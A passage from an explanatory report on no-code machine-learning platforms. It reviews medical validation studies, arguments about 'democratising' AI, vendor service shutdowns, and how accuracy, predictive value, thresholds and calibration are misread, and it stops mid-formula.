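Neuro-T and VLAD held up well. Create ML did worst at the fourth hospital, where it scored 49.9 per cent, not far above the 41 per cent that labelling every image "early cancer" would have scored. Create ML took three minutes to train, while Neuro-T took almost 27 hours.

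All three tools scored highest at the first hospital, which had also supplied some of the training images, though none of those were used for testing. Training on images from the same hospital may have helped, but that hospital also had the largest share of advanced cancers, which the models generally recognised best. The results from the other three hospitals are a better guide to how the models would perform at a new one.

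Gong and colleagues had earlier coded a model by hand from the same 3,828 images. Neuro-T beat that model's internal accuracy of 67.3 per cent. The comparison on outside images is weaker, because the coded model's 79.2 per cent came from a different set of only 240 images, including three advanced cancers. The builders were also not novices. They had made the coded model themselves, and they ran many experiments with the no-code tools to find the best settings.

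Other outside tests also point in different directions. Wong, O’Byrne and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, review several:

- A code-free model that screens for diabetic eye disease kept almost all of its performance on outside images. Sensitivity went from 96 to 94 per cent and specificity, the share of negative cases that it clears, from 98 to 97 per cent.
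- A model that predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina fell from 86.5 to 78.6 per cent accuracy.
- A model that identifies the stages of cataract surgery on video slipped only from 96 to 93 per cent accuracy, but its precision dropped from 81 to 54 per cent.

### What "comparable to experts" means in each study

Claims that no-code models are "comparable to experts" are based on different comparisons. The experts are usually AI specialists and only occasionally doctors.

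| Study | Compared with | Same data for both? | Outside test? | Builder of the no-code model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faes and colleagues | Other teams' published models | Not necessarily | Skin images only | Two physicians, after ten hours of study |
| Touma and colleagues | An AI researcher's models | Yes | No | A trainee who had used such a tool before |
| Wagner and colleagues | Their own custom model | Yes | Yes, four sets | The team behind the custom model |
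| Gong and colleagues | Their own earlier coded model | For training only | Yes, four hospitals | The team behind the coded model |
| Shuchami and colleagues | Their own hand-tuned models | Yes | No | A chat assistant, with a prompt from the team |

The Montreal study gives the clearest comparison of a clinician with a specialist. The retinopathy study gives the clearest comparison of the two kinds of model on outside data, and is the only one in the table to report that its models matched doctors. Both models did about as well as senior paediatric ophthalmologists at telling healthy images from diseased ones.

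The study by Faes and colleagues had the least experienced builders, but even they had specialists close at hand, since three of the 17 people who wrote the paper were affiliated with the AI company DeepMind. None of the five studies measures what a clinician working alone would achieve with data that nobody else had prepared or checked.

Wong and colleagues had the same difficulty matching code-free studies with custom ones. For diabetic eye disease, they could not find a custom model built on the same data, so they compared the code-free model with one from India that used different patients. Such comparisons can show that both methods work reasonably well, but not which is better.

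### A score of 80 per cent on a meaningless task

Even an internal test can mislead, as Jungo and Hewer (2023) showed in *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images*. At the Institute of Pathology in Bern, they uploaded up to 14 microscope images of each patient's brain tissue to Google AutoML and Microsoft Custom Vision. They tested the platforms on three diagnostic tasks and on negative controls, in which there was nothing medical to learn. In one control, the model had to tell whether the laboratory had given the case an even or an odd number.

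These are the scores that the platforms reported for precision and recall:

| Task | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Glioma (a tumour that starts in the brain) or a tumour that spread from elsewhere | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| Tumour or reactive, non-cancerous tissue | 94.1% | 96.7% |
| Which of two types of glioma | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| Control: even or odd case number | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| Control: images from the same cases, divided at random into two groups | 45.3% | 45.5% |

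Random guessing should score about 50 per cent on either control. The platforms reported about 80 per cent on the case-number control because their test images came from the same cases as the training images, so a model could learn what each tumour looked like and associate it with a group. In the other control, every case had images in both groups, so recognising the case did not help and the score was at chance level.

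Jungo and Hewer then tested the odd–even models on images not used in training. Google's model labelled 82 per cent of the odd images correctly but only 34 per cent of the even ones, and Microsoft's labelled 88 and 6 per cent correctly. Both models labelled most images "odd", and their accuracy averaged over the two groups was about half.

In the same check, on images from 28 new cases, the models trained on real diagnoses still recognised 95 to 98 per cent of the gliomas and of the tumours from elsewhere. The platforms' scores had therefore been about right for the real task, but they were worthless for the meaningless one, and users could not tell the difference from the results page. Jungo and Hewer call their check external validation, but the slides all came from their own laboratory and scanner, so it does not show how the models would do in another hospital.

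They also found a model relying on a shortcut. After training on a few images of lung and liver, it seemed to tell them apart accurately, but it classified a small piece of liver on an empty background as lung. It had apparently learned how much of the picture the tissue filled. Adding a few similar images to the training set fixed the problem, but finding it took someone who knew what liver looks like and thought to try an awkward example.

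### Studies from 2026 on Google's platform

Three studies from the summer of 2026 used Google's Vertex AI platform. The largest, *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* (Bachir, Bachir and colleagues, September 2026), used 9,540 public photographs of the retina, half of which showed signs of glaucoma serious enough for referral to a specialist. Training took just under two hours. On 954 test images, the model had an average precision of 0.974 and correctly classified 91 per cent of the glaucoma images and 94 per cent of the others.

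These are strong results for so little work, but the test was easy. The photographs were already cropped and centred, and glaucoma was far more common among them than in a real screening programme. The study split the data by image rather than by patient, so one of a person's eyes could be in the training set and the other in the test set. The brain-tissue controls show how much this can affect results, but its effect here is unknown. The study did not compare the classifier with doctors or with a custom model.

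Bachir and colleagues write that building a model without code "should not be interpreted as eliminating the need for methodological expertise". Somebody still has to find representative data and reliable labels, keep test information out of the training set, choose suitable performance measures and test the model elsewhere.

Much the same team had published *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* (Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues, 2026) two weeks earlier. The model's average precision was 0.987, higher than the glaucoma model's, but it detected only 77 per cent of the fractures at the default threshold. The test set had 42 X-rays. The published percentages would fit 13 fractures, three of which the model missed, but the team had not kept the raw counts.

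The retinal-scan study by Ferro Desideri and colleagues has the same weakness. They trained a model on 434 public scans and report precision and recall of 97.6 per cent, equivalent to one mistake in 42 test images. A second mistake would have lowered the score to about 95 per cent. The public data did not identify patients, so scans of the same eye may have been in both the training and the test set. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images*, a study of rare brain diseases, likewise recommends that future work separate the data by patient and test on scans from other institutions.

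The three Vertex AI studies describe their weaknesses more fully than the 2019 work did, but they do not test the models more rigorously. None has an external validation, while the 2019 trial had at least one. They further support the well-established finding that a platform can produce a high internal score in an afternoon.

### Models that the builder cannot inspect

Google did not tell Bachir and colleagues which neural network its platform had chosen for the glaucoma images or exactly how the network was trained. They point out that other researchers cannot rebuild the model exactly as a result, and that uploading the same data may produce a different model after the vendor updates its software. In the fracture study, the platform did not display a version number for the team to record.

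Jungo and Hewer wanted to examine the images their models had misclassified, but both platforms displayed the images without their file names, which made it hard to trace the patients. In two runs with identical images, Google's platform recognised 179 of 188 gliomas in one and 181 in the other.

Wong and colleagues think it plausible that custom models give clinicians more insight, because a specialist chooses the network and adjusts it by hand. This helps anyone who wants to repeat or repair the work. It is less useful to a doctor who wants to know why the model flagged a particular patient, because a neural network has no readable rule for its decisions, even when its design is public.

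Heat maps help partly, by colouring the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Touma and colleagues made them for the trainee's model and the researcher's, and found that both models generally relied on similar, medically sensible parts of the retina. But they looked at only one correctly classified image per category, and heat maps of misclassified images might look quite different. None of the three platforms in the papilledema study had a built-in way to make heat maps.

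No-code tools also don't have to keep a model's design secret; some vendors choose to. VLAD and Medic Mind let the user choose the type of network, and a chat assistant produces code that a specialist can read and run again, even if the person who asked for it cannot. A hospital can test a model on its own patients just as easily when the design is secret, and that test is more useful than knowing the design for deciding whether the model works.

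### Results beyond diagnosis

Measured results from outside medicine are much scarcer. The brain-tissue study does involve microscopy, so its methods, though not its scores, would carry over to a biologist sorting cells or a geologist sorting minerals.

Wong and colleagues describe a team that used Amazon Forecast, a no-code service, to predict how many patients would arrive each day at a Brazilian eye hospital. With records of 356,611 visits, the forecasts were off by about 12 per cent overall. The model predicted a number rather than a category, so it was not a classifier, but it used the kind of records that many organisations already keep.

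The review pairs it with a coded model that predicts missed appointments, the clinic manager's problem, at seven children's eye departments in the United States. For patients returning for a follow-up, the model had an AUC of 0.90. It caught 45 per cent of the no-shows, and 88 per cent of its warnings were right. For new patients, the AUC was only 0.64, the model caught 14 per cent of the no-shows, and three out of four warnings were false. One of the most useful columns was the number of previous visits, which is zero for new patients. Specialists built that model, but a model built on a no-code platform would lack the same information.

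## Who gains from easier access and who does not

Vendors often say that no-code platforms democratise machine learning. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things that people mean by the word. The clinic manager's classifier for missed appointments can illustrate all of them:

| What more people get | What it would mean at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Use of AI | Receptionists can look up which patients are likely to miss an appointment |
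| The ability to build it | The manager trains a classifier on the clinic's own records |
| The profits | The clinic or its patients receive part of what the vendor earns |
| A say in decisions | Patients help decide whether the clinic may double-book the people it flags |

No-code tools mainly let more people build and use machine learning models. Seger and colleagues list tools from Microsoft, Google, H2O and Amazon among the ways to bring more people into AI development. Once a clinic manager has published a classifier, the receptionists can use it too. If it helps the clinic fill more appointments, the clinic keeps the extra income, but the vendor keeps its own profits and the patients have no more say than before.

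The meanings can also conflict. If the clinic asked its patients, they might prefer that nobody build the classifier. Seger and colleagues therefore argue that wider access has no moral value by itself, only value that depends on what the people affected want. They call "AI democratisation" a "(mostly) unfortunate term" because it suggests that the decision to spread the technology was democratic, when usually a company made it. They propose calling wider access "broad accessibility" instead. *Understanding “Democratization” in NLP and ML Research* (2024) likewise warns that loose use of the word can misrepresent progress towards public control of AI.

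### The argument over giving the public a say

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, objects to something more specific than the title suggests. The target is the call for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Easier tools are a separate matter. Himmelreich gives five objections:

- AI does not raise the kind of demand for legitimacy that public participation would answer.
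- Participation overlaps with existing forms of governance.
- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

A patients' panel for every classifier would take up the clinic's staff time and might hear mostly from people who are free on weekday afternoons. Health regulators and courts already have powers over how the clinic treats patients. Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic than add participation.

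In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin (2024) replies that Himmelreich addresses only one meaning of “democratisation” and one way of pursuing it. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight sceptical arguments as initially plausible but mistaken, though they accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

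For no-code tools, the best reply is to the objection about overlap with existing governance. A regulator can only oversee classifiers it knows about, and a manager can build one in an afternoon without a purchase or project plan that would alert anyone. The manager's seemingly technical choice of threshold decides which patients the clinic double-books. The objection about cost still holds, so this reply does not justify a panel for every classifier, but it does support giving existing institutions a way to find out about small ones, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends.

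### Researchers and clinicians

For researchers outside computing, the tools mainly save time choosing and tuning a model. Padmanabhan, Yuan and colleagues (2019) tried to measure this saving in *Physician-Friendly Machine Learning*. They gave a graduate student two public sets of patient records, and about two weeks for each, to predict which patients had heart disease. The student could already program and had earned an A in a machine learning course. The team then ran auto-sklearn, an AutoML package for Python, on the same records and tested both sets of models on the same held-back patients.

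| Records | Builder | Accuracy | AUC | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 303 patients | Student | 84% | 0.82 | 432 hours |
| 303 patients | auto-sklearn | 85% | 0.93 | 30 minutes |
| 70,000 patients | Student | 74% | 0.73 | 360 hours |
| 70,000 patients | auto-sklearn | 74% | 0.80 | 30 minutes |

This is the source of the comparison between half an hour and some 400 hours, which overstates the saving. The student spent 18 days on the smaller set and 15 on the larger one. The figures of 432 and 360 hours equal 24 hours for each of those days, so they appear to include nights. They also include time spent setting up the project, learning the software library and waiting for the computer, which needed almost a day to tune one of the models. The student had found a good model for the smaller set on the first day and for the larger set after seven days. A fairer comparison is half an hour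 against a day or a week, which is still a large saving.

The automated models and the student's models were about equally accurate. On the smaller dataset, they differed by one patient in a test set of 100. The automated models had clearly higher AUCs, which Padmanabhan and colleagues take as a sign that they generalise much better, but part of the gap may come from how the student's AUCs were calculated. Those AUCs are suspiciously close to the student's accuracies, which would happen if somebody had calculated them from yes-or-no answers instead of graded scores. That method understates how well a model ranks patients.

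The experiment also required some code. Auto-sklearn needs four lines of Python to load the software, create a classifier, train it and make predictions, plus a little more to read in the data. The student wrote several hundred lines. A chat assistant can now write the four lines on request, so the need for code matters less than it did in 2019, and less than the condition of the data. Neither dataset had missing values, every patient already had a label, and earlier researchers had narrowed the smaller dataset from 76 columns to 13. Engineers ran the software, and no physician took part. A physician starting from a hospital's own records would have to find, clean and label them before the half-hour began.

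Clinicians who use a no-code platform don't have to wait for a machine-learning specialist. A trainee in Montreal built models nearly as accurate as an AI researcher's, but only after a retinal surgeon had labelled every scan. Clinicians at a large hospital can often find thousands of images and a colleague to label them. Lin points out that funding and the supply of digitised medical data strongly influence which health problems AI systems are built for. Doctors who treat a rare disease, or whose clinics keep records on paper, may have access to the same platform but no data to upload.

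### Students and teachers

Even a poor classifier can be useful in a classroom if students learn why it is poor. *Using No-Code AI to Teach Machine Learning in Higher Education* (Sundberg and Holmström, 2024) describes a master's-level course at Umeå University in Sweden that took this approach. The 19 students had backgrounds in subjects such as business and behavioural science, and two had experience in computer science. After a three-hour workshop, they split into two groups to help a fictional welding company tell good welds from bad in photographs.

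The teachers deliberately supplied only 157 images, too few for a good model whatever settings the students chose. At the next session, most of the students' questions were about the data, and the students concluded that they needed more. They collected images from social media, image searches and public collections. One group wrote down criteria for a good weld so that its members would label images consistently. That group also spent more time considering why its models made particular predictions.

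The other group made its collection four to five times as large by zooming, cropping and rotating its images, and its models made fewer errors. If the students did this before the platform split the images into training and test sets, versions of the same weld could have ended up in both. Part of the improvement might then be illusory, as it was with the odd and even case numbers in Bern.

One student wrote that a lack of programming skills had always kept them from trying AI, and that this course had taught them more about it than all the others combined. Another had learned "that data matters! The choice, generating and cleansing of data is crucial." These comments suggest that removing the code left students more time for the data. They are weak evidence that the students learned more than they would have by writing code, because the study had no comparison group and the researchers relied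 on coursework, feedback and their own observations.

The tool did not save the teachers much preparation. They still had to find a suitable problem, check that students could collect enough images, and set up the accounts with the vendor's help. They also had to explain overfitting, biased data and the choice of a threshold themselves.

### Small firms and public bodies

In *Democratisation of Usable Machine Learning in Computer Vision*, Bond, Koene and colleagues (2019) expected that easier tools would let small companies use machine learning without hiring a data scientist, and that the technology could become as common as spreadsheets. They named agriculture as an industry that was far behind and had much to gain. They also expected people without training to release inaccurate or biased models by accident, and compared them to drivers, who don't need to understand the engine but do need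 to know the rules of the road.

For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people who used machine learning in their work or directed its use. Most worked at startups, some with fewer than 15 employees, and the others included an investor and an official in a city's analytics office. Many wrote their own models, so they were not typical no-code users, but their difficulties show what a smaller organisation may still lack even when it has people who can program.

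Seven interviewees had trouble hiring people with machine learning skills, a problem a no-code tool might have eased. Nearly every organisation also struggled to collect enough data of the right kind. A shopping startup recommended products from a small set of familiar brands because their records were clean. It had considered promoting a wider range, but cleaning the other brands' records would have cost too much. The shortage of clean data hurt the smaller brands as well as the startup.

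Computing cost money too. One startup trained a model on videos of dogs, and the model's performance sometimes dropped unpredictably after retraining on new videos. Large companies often train several models on the same data and keep the best, but this startup could not afford to. It could keep old versions of its models and data only because Google had awarded it free cloud credit.

Six of the 17 wondered whether machine learning was worth the trouble. One of them, at a property company, had given up on automating valuations because prices depend on changing human tastes and the company would never have enough data. But the company found its models accurate enough for the reports on property condition that regulators required. A small firm can evidently benefit from a mediocre model, but someone has to recognise a task for which the model is good enough.

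Judging the models was harder still. Most interviewees worried about releasing a biased one, but none described an effective way to check for unfairness. A health startup considered its model's blind spots "low risk" because a mistake would mean a procedure costing $300 instead of $50 to $60. Testing less would save the firm money but leave the patient to pay for the mistake, and Hopkins and Booth remark that the person receiving the treatment might not agree that the risk is low.

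Some of these costs have fallen since 2021. An AI agent could now clean the shopping startup's product records far more cheaply than a team of engineers could then, but somebody would still have to film the videos of unusual dog breeds.

There is much less evidence on public bodies. The city official's models were mostly quick prototypes, and the official was the only interviewee who described efforts to write down what the team had learned about its data. Such records would help any public body using a no-code tool, since a classifier may stay in use after the employee who built it has left, but one interview is not enough to tell how common the practice is.

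### People in poorer countries

A tool that does part of a specialist's work should be most useful where specialists are scarce. Lin gives the example of a Google system that screens for diabetic eye disease in India, which has far too few eye doctors for the number of people with diabetes. The example shows that wider use can help patients, but because Google developed the system, it does not show that Indian clinics could build their own.

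Building a classifier takes more than a free account. Seger and colleagues list fast internet, data storage, computing power, good data and cyber security as significant barriers in countries with few resources. They take the list from a World Economic Forum article and do not measure how many people each barrier stops. They suggest that investment in infrastructure or remote access to equipment elsewhere could lower these barriers.

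Cloud platforms already provide remote access of this kind, because the training runs on the vendor's computers. A builder with a cheap laptop can train a large neural network, but only after uploading the examples. Uploading 4,000 photographs of 3 megabytes each takes about 16 minutes at 100 megabits per second but more than 13 hours at 2 megabits per second, and a dropped connection may force the builder to start again.

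A hospital's data can matter more than its country's wealth. The Brazilian eye hospital that forecast its daily arrivals had hundreds of thousands of past visits to learn from. A hospital in a much richer country that had only just switched from paper would have had less data to learn from.

### What the vendors gain, and what happens when a service closes

A cloud vendor can charge for training a classifier and then for as long as it runs. Easier tools bring in customers who would never have rented a server to run their own code. Seger and colleagues note that companies promising to democratise AI generally still charge for their more powerful tools. They also quote Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said in 2021 that it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to a handful of companies on the US West Coast. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which sell three of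 the best-known no-code services, are all based there.

Customers can also become dependent on one supplier. Two language-learning startups interviewed by Hopkins and Booth found that their users expected translations at least as good as Google Translate's. The startups could not afford Google's service and lacked the data and computing power to match it. They built their own models and offered fewer features. A property company stopped using other firms' models because it could not inspect them when something went wrong. Suppliers' undocumented software changes had also introduced errors into the company's data.

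A supplier can also close the service. Google used to let people train text classifiers without code through AutoML Text. According to a notice quoted in *Vertex AI AutoML text training*, a question on Google's user forum, customers could not train or update these models after 15 September 2024 and could use existing ones only until 15 June 2025. Google Cloud's *Migrating to Gemini* confirms that the company no longer supports AutoML Text and directs customers to its Gemini language models.

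A Microsoft customer could have to replace an image classifier twice because Microsoft retires the service behind it. A reply in *Model missing in Computer vision*, a thread on Microsoft's help forum, explains that Microsoft retired one way of training image classifiers on 31 March 2025, so requests to those models now fail. It recommends rebuilding the model from the same images in Custom Vision, another Microsoft service. But Microsoft plans to retire Custom Vision too, and will support existing customers until 25 September 2028 (*What is Custom Vision?*). Pruteanu (2025) had received the notice by October 2025 and asked how to move a system that finds stamps and signatures (*How to migrate stamp and signature detection from customvision.ai?*). Custom Vision is also one of the two platforms that Jungo and Hewer tested on brain tissue.

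Smaller vendors close services too. The Umeå students used a platform called Peltarion, which no longer existed by the time the study of their course came out.

Customers can sometimes keep their work when a service closes. Google Cloud set 30 September 2025 as the end date for one of its translation services but kept customers' own models available through another. Microsoft lets Custom Vision users export trained models to their own devices, where the models could keep working after the service ends. The replacement may also be better, since a modern language model can often sort texts into categories without any training examples.

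The builder still has to do work that the no-code tool was supposed to remove. Somebody must run an exported model on the organisation's own computers. A model rebuilt on another platform may make different mistakes even with the same images, so a clinic that had tested the old model would have to test the new one. The clinic may also have fewer ways to investigate those mistakes. Google Cloud will shut down Vertex Explainable AI, a tool for seeing what influenced a model's predictions, on 16 March 2027. A team that wrote its own code with free software can keep running the same version as long as it has a computer that supports it.

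### Whether easier access narrows inequality

Supporters expect that easier access will reduce inequality, while sceptics think it helps most those who already have data and technical training. Each side is right about a different kind of inequality, because building a useful classifier takes both suitable data and skill, and no-code tools supply only part of the skill.

Suppose two hospitals each have 10,000 labelled scans, but only one has a data science team. A no-code platform saves that team some time and lets the other hospital build a classifier, which it could not do before. A village clinic with paper records gains almost nothing. The platform therefore narrows the gap between the hospitals but leaves the clinic further behind both.

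The studies fit this pattern. The Montreal trainee and the Umeå students had images and did not need a programmer. The startups in Hopkins and Booth's study lacked data even though they had programmers.

The evidence that technical training gives people an advantage predates today's chat assistants. Most of the non-experts surveyed in 2018 could already program, and so could the AutoML users whom Xin and colleagues interviewed. Chat assistants have probably made programming skill less of an advantage, but they have done less to reduce differences in who has good data. They can also explain what a test score means, though builders with statistical training are more likely to ask.

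Lin also questions whether more varied builders produce more varied classifiers. Many builders start from the same pre-trained models and public data, so their classifiers may repeat the same mistakes about the same people. Someone wrongly rejected by one classifier could then be wrongly rejected by others. In Umeå, both groups of students settled on the same pre-trained network, EfficientNetB0, which shows how easily builders working separately can end up with the same starting point. This did little harm in an exercise about welds, and the students still had to choose their own images and labels.

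Which gap matters more depends on who uses the tools. Interviews with 17 people and a course for 19 students cannot show who they are, and both predate ChatGPT. We would need current figures on builders' occupations, countries and training, and on how many of their classifiers are put into use. Vendors could compile part of this from their customer accounts. Counting accounts alone would not be enough, because a student sorting photographs of welds would count the same as a hospital sorting patients.

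## How accuracy and other scores are misread

Once a platform has trained a classifier, the builder has to decide from a page of scores whether it is good enough to use. *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (2018) describes how people without training made that decision. Yang, Suh and colleagues interviewed 14 non-experts, meaning people who were building a model for their own purposes without a degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or AI. The 14 included a botanist, an artist and several software engineers. The team also interviewed 10 consultants who helped such people, and surveyed another 98 non-experts online.

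Almost all the non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success. None mentioned overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. Most considered the job finished once the accuracy was "good enough", and some put their model into use on that basis. None of those interviewed doubted that their model was valid. The consultants trusted the results less and watched a new model closely for weeks after it went into use.

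Some of these people needed only a rough score. One developer trained a sensor to recognise household sounds, such as the microwave finishing. It worked only in the developer's home, which was the only place it had to work. Relying on accuracy alone becomes a problem when the model makes decisions about other people.

Graphical interfaces do not seem to have caused the mistakes. Only one of the 98 survey respondents could not program, and most of the non-experts preferred to work in a code editor. The consultants, who were more careful, preferred drag-and-drop tools. This suggests that the non-experts lacked statistical training, whichever tool they used. But Yang and colleagues recruited their respondents through online boards for machine learning hobbyists and the mailing lists of a technology company and two universities, so programmers were probably overrepresented. The study also recorded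 what people said about their work, and someone who never mentions overfitting may still know about it.

### One classifier and 10,000 people

Suppose a builder trains a classifier to screen 10,000 people for a disease. Its prevalence, meaning how common the positive category is among the cases, is 2 per cent, so 200 people have the disease. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. It finds 180 of the 200 people who are ill and clears 8,820 of the 9,800 who are not:

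| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Does not have it | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The classifier is right about 9,000 of 10,000 people, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. Only 180 of the 1,160 people it flags are ill, or 15.5 per cent. A builder who sees only the accuracy might tell a flagged person that they are 90 per cent likely to be ill.

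A model that always predicts "no" would be right about all 9,800 healthy people and miss everyone who is ill. Its accuracy would be 98 per cent, so a builder who compared only accuracy would choose it over the classifier. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, suggest also looking at balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The model that always predicts "no" gets 50 per cent on this measure, and the classifier gets 90 per cent.

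The classifier may still be useful even though most of its flags are wrong. A flagged person has a 15.5 per cent chance of being ill, compared with 2 per cent for the whole group, and only 20 of the 8,840 people it does not flag are ill. If the next step is a cheap and harmless second test, the clinic can find 180 of the 200 ill people by testing 1,160 people instead of all 10,000. If the next step is surgery, 980 healthy people would have a needless operation.

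The F1 score leaves out the people a model correctly clears. Baygin and colleagues give an example of a model that finds 90 cases, misses 10 and raises 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.90 whether it correctly clears nobody or 10,000 people. The score also depends on which category counts as positive. In another of their examples, swapping the two categories raises F1 from 0.73 to 0.98 without changing any predictions.

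Readers can check some published scores without seeing the data. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity:

> accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of positive and negative cases in the test, so it must lie between the two. If a vendor advertises 95 per cent accuracy, 90 per cent sensitivity and 92 per cent specificity, the three figures cannot all come from the same test at the same threshold.

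### Why a flag means less when the disease is rare

The positive predictive value depends on the prevalence as well as on the classifier:

> positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line is the share of all people whom the classifier flags correctly. The bottom line adds those it flags by mistake. For a classifier with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives:

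| Prevalence | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 15.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

Builders often collect equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because a model learns little about a category with few examples. If the test set for a disease classifier has the same balance, the results page might show a precision of 90 per cent. That figure is correct for the test set, but it would badly mislead a clinic where 2 per cent of patients have the disease.

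The glaucoma model built on Google's platform in 2026 had a measured sensitivity of 91 per cent and specificity of 94 per cent. In a balanced collection, where half the cases are glaucoma, about 94 per cent of its flags would be right. In a screening programme where 2 per cent of people had glaucoma, only 24 per cent would be right, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. That assumption may not hold. Baygin and colleagues warn that a change in prevalence usually comes with a different mix of patients, which can alter both measures.

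Average precision also depends on prevalence. For one set of simulated scores, Baygin and colleagues calculated an average precision of 0.88 when half the cases were positive and 0.35 when 1 per cent were. The model separated the two groups equally well each time, with an AUC of 0.87. An average precision of 0.95 on a balanced test set may therefore be less impressive than 0.60 on a set where positives are rare.

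### Choosing the threshold

The default threshold is usually 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It suits a builder for whom a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad.

Suppose instead that a missed case costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and that the scores are accurate probabilities. Out of 100 people with a score of 0.1, 10 are ill. Leaving all of them alone means 10 missed cases at a cost of 9 each, or 90. Flagging all of them means 90 false alarms at a cost of 1 each, also 90. Above 0.1, flagging is cheaper, so the threshold should be 0.1. In general:

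> threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case costs 9, and 30 of the 100 people with a score of 0.3 are real cases. With the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier would ignore all 100, which would cost 270. Flagging them would cost 70. If an unexpected empty slot costs a clinic five times as much as an unnecessary phone call, its manager should use a threshold of one sixth, or about 0.17.

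Doctors must choose a threshold when they use ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and can help them decide between advanced and conservative surgery. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the commonly recommended threshold of 10 per cent means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5 to 40 per cent. If specialists in one disease disagree that much about how many unnecessary operations are acceptable, a software company cannot choose one default threshold that suits all its customers.

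Accuracy can even be higher for a model with wrong probabilities than for one with correct ones. Imagine 100 people who each have a 20 per cent chance of being ill, and a clinic that sensibly flags anyone whose estimated risk is above a threshold of 0.1, or 10 per cent. A model that estimates their risk correctly flags them all and is right about 20 of them, while a model that wrongly puts their risk at 5 per cent flags none and is right about 80. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that F1 and every other measure based on yes-or-no answers can also give wrong probabilities a better score, except when the threshold is 0.5 or equals the prevalence.

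Baygin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a threshold on simulated data. One case in ten was positive, and a missed case cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. They chose each threshold on one set of 2,000 cases and measured the results on another:

| Threshold | How they chose it | Sensitivity | Share of flags that are right | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | Highest F1 | 78% | 70% | 474 |
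| 0.50 | Default | 82% | 60% | 414 |
| 0.35 | Lowest cost | 92% | 44% | 280 |
| 0.28 | Sensitivity of at least 95% | 95% | 35% | 274 |

The threshold with the best F1 had the highest cost. The threshold chosen for the lowest cost had the second-lowest cost on the new cases, by a small margin, because those cases differed slightly by chance from the ones used to choose it.

The formula would have put the threshold at 1/21, or about 0.05, far below any in the table. The gap arises because the simulated scores were not accurate probabilities. The published results imply that only about 5 per cent of the cases with scores between 0.28 and 0.35 were positive. A builder who applied the formula to these scores would have raised far too many false alarms.

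### Why a displayed "confidence" need not be a probability

An image classifier may display "melanoma, confidence 94%". The software typically calculates this figure by converting a neural network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. This step does not ensure that 94 out of 100 predictions with this score are right, even though the numbers look like probabilities. Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Baygin and colleagues cite earlier research that found modern neural networks are often overconfident.

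They also constructed three versions of the same model to show that the usual scores do not detect the problem. One version stated the right probabilities for 5,000 simulated cases, one was underconfident and one was overconfident. Their formula gives figures such as these:

| Real chance of being positive | Underconfident version shows | Overconfident version shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 1% |
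| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% | 94% |

All three versions had an accuracy of 76.9 per cent and an AUC of 0.825. At a threshold of 0.5 they made identical decisions, so any of them would serve equally well for someone who only wanted yes-or-no answers at that threshold. But at a threshold of 0.1, the overconfident version would flag only people whose real chance was at least 25 per cent. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but doctors who followed the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

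A model can also be well calibrated on balanced data but give the wrong probabilities in a population with a different proportion of ill people. Suppose it was trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people and gives somebody a 90 per cent chance of being ill, or odds of 9 to 1. In a population where 2 per cent are ill, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of even. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 49, or a chance of 15.5 per cent, but the model would still display 90 per cent. The correction is simple, but the builder has to know the real prevalence, and it works only if ill people have similar data in both settings and healthy people do too.

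A basic check is to add up the model's probabilities for the test cases and compare the total with the number of positive cases. If the probabilities add up to 60 and only 20 people are ill, they are too high on average. A fuller check is to group the test cases by score and count the positive cases in each group, but this takes more test cases than many builders have.

### What 45 correct answers out of 50 can show

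A classifier that gets 45 of 50 test cases right has a measured accuracy of 90 per cent. Another 50 cases from the same source would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method that Baygin and colleagues set out, estimates the range of true rates that fit the result:

> (p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
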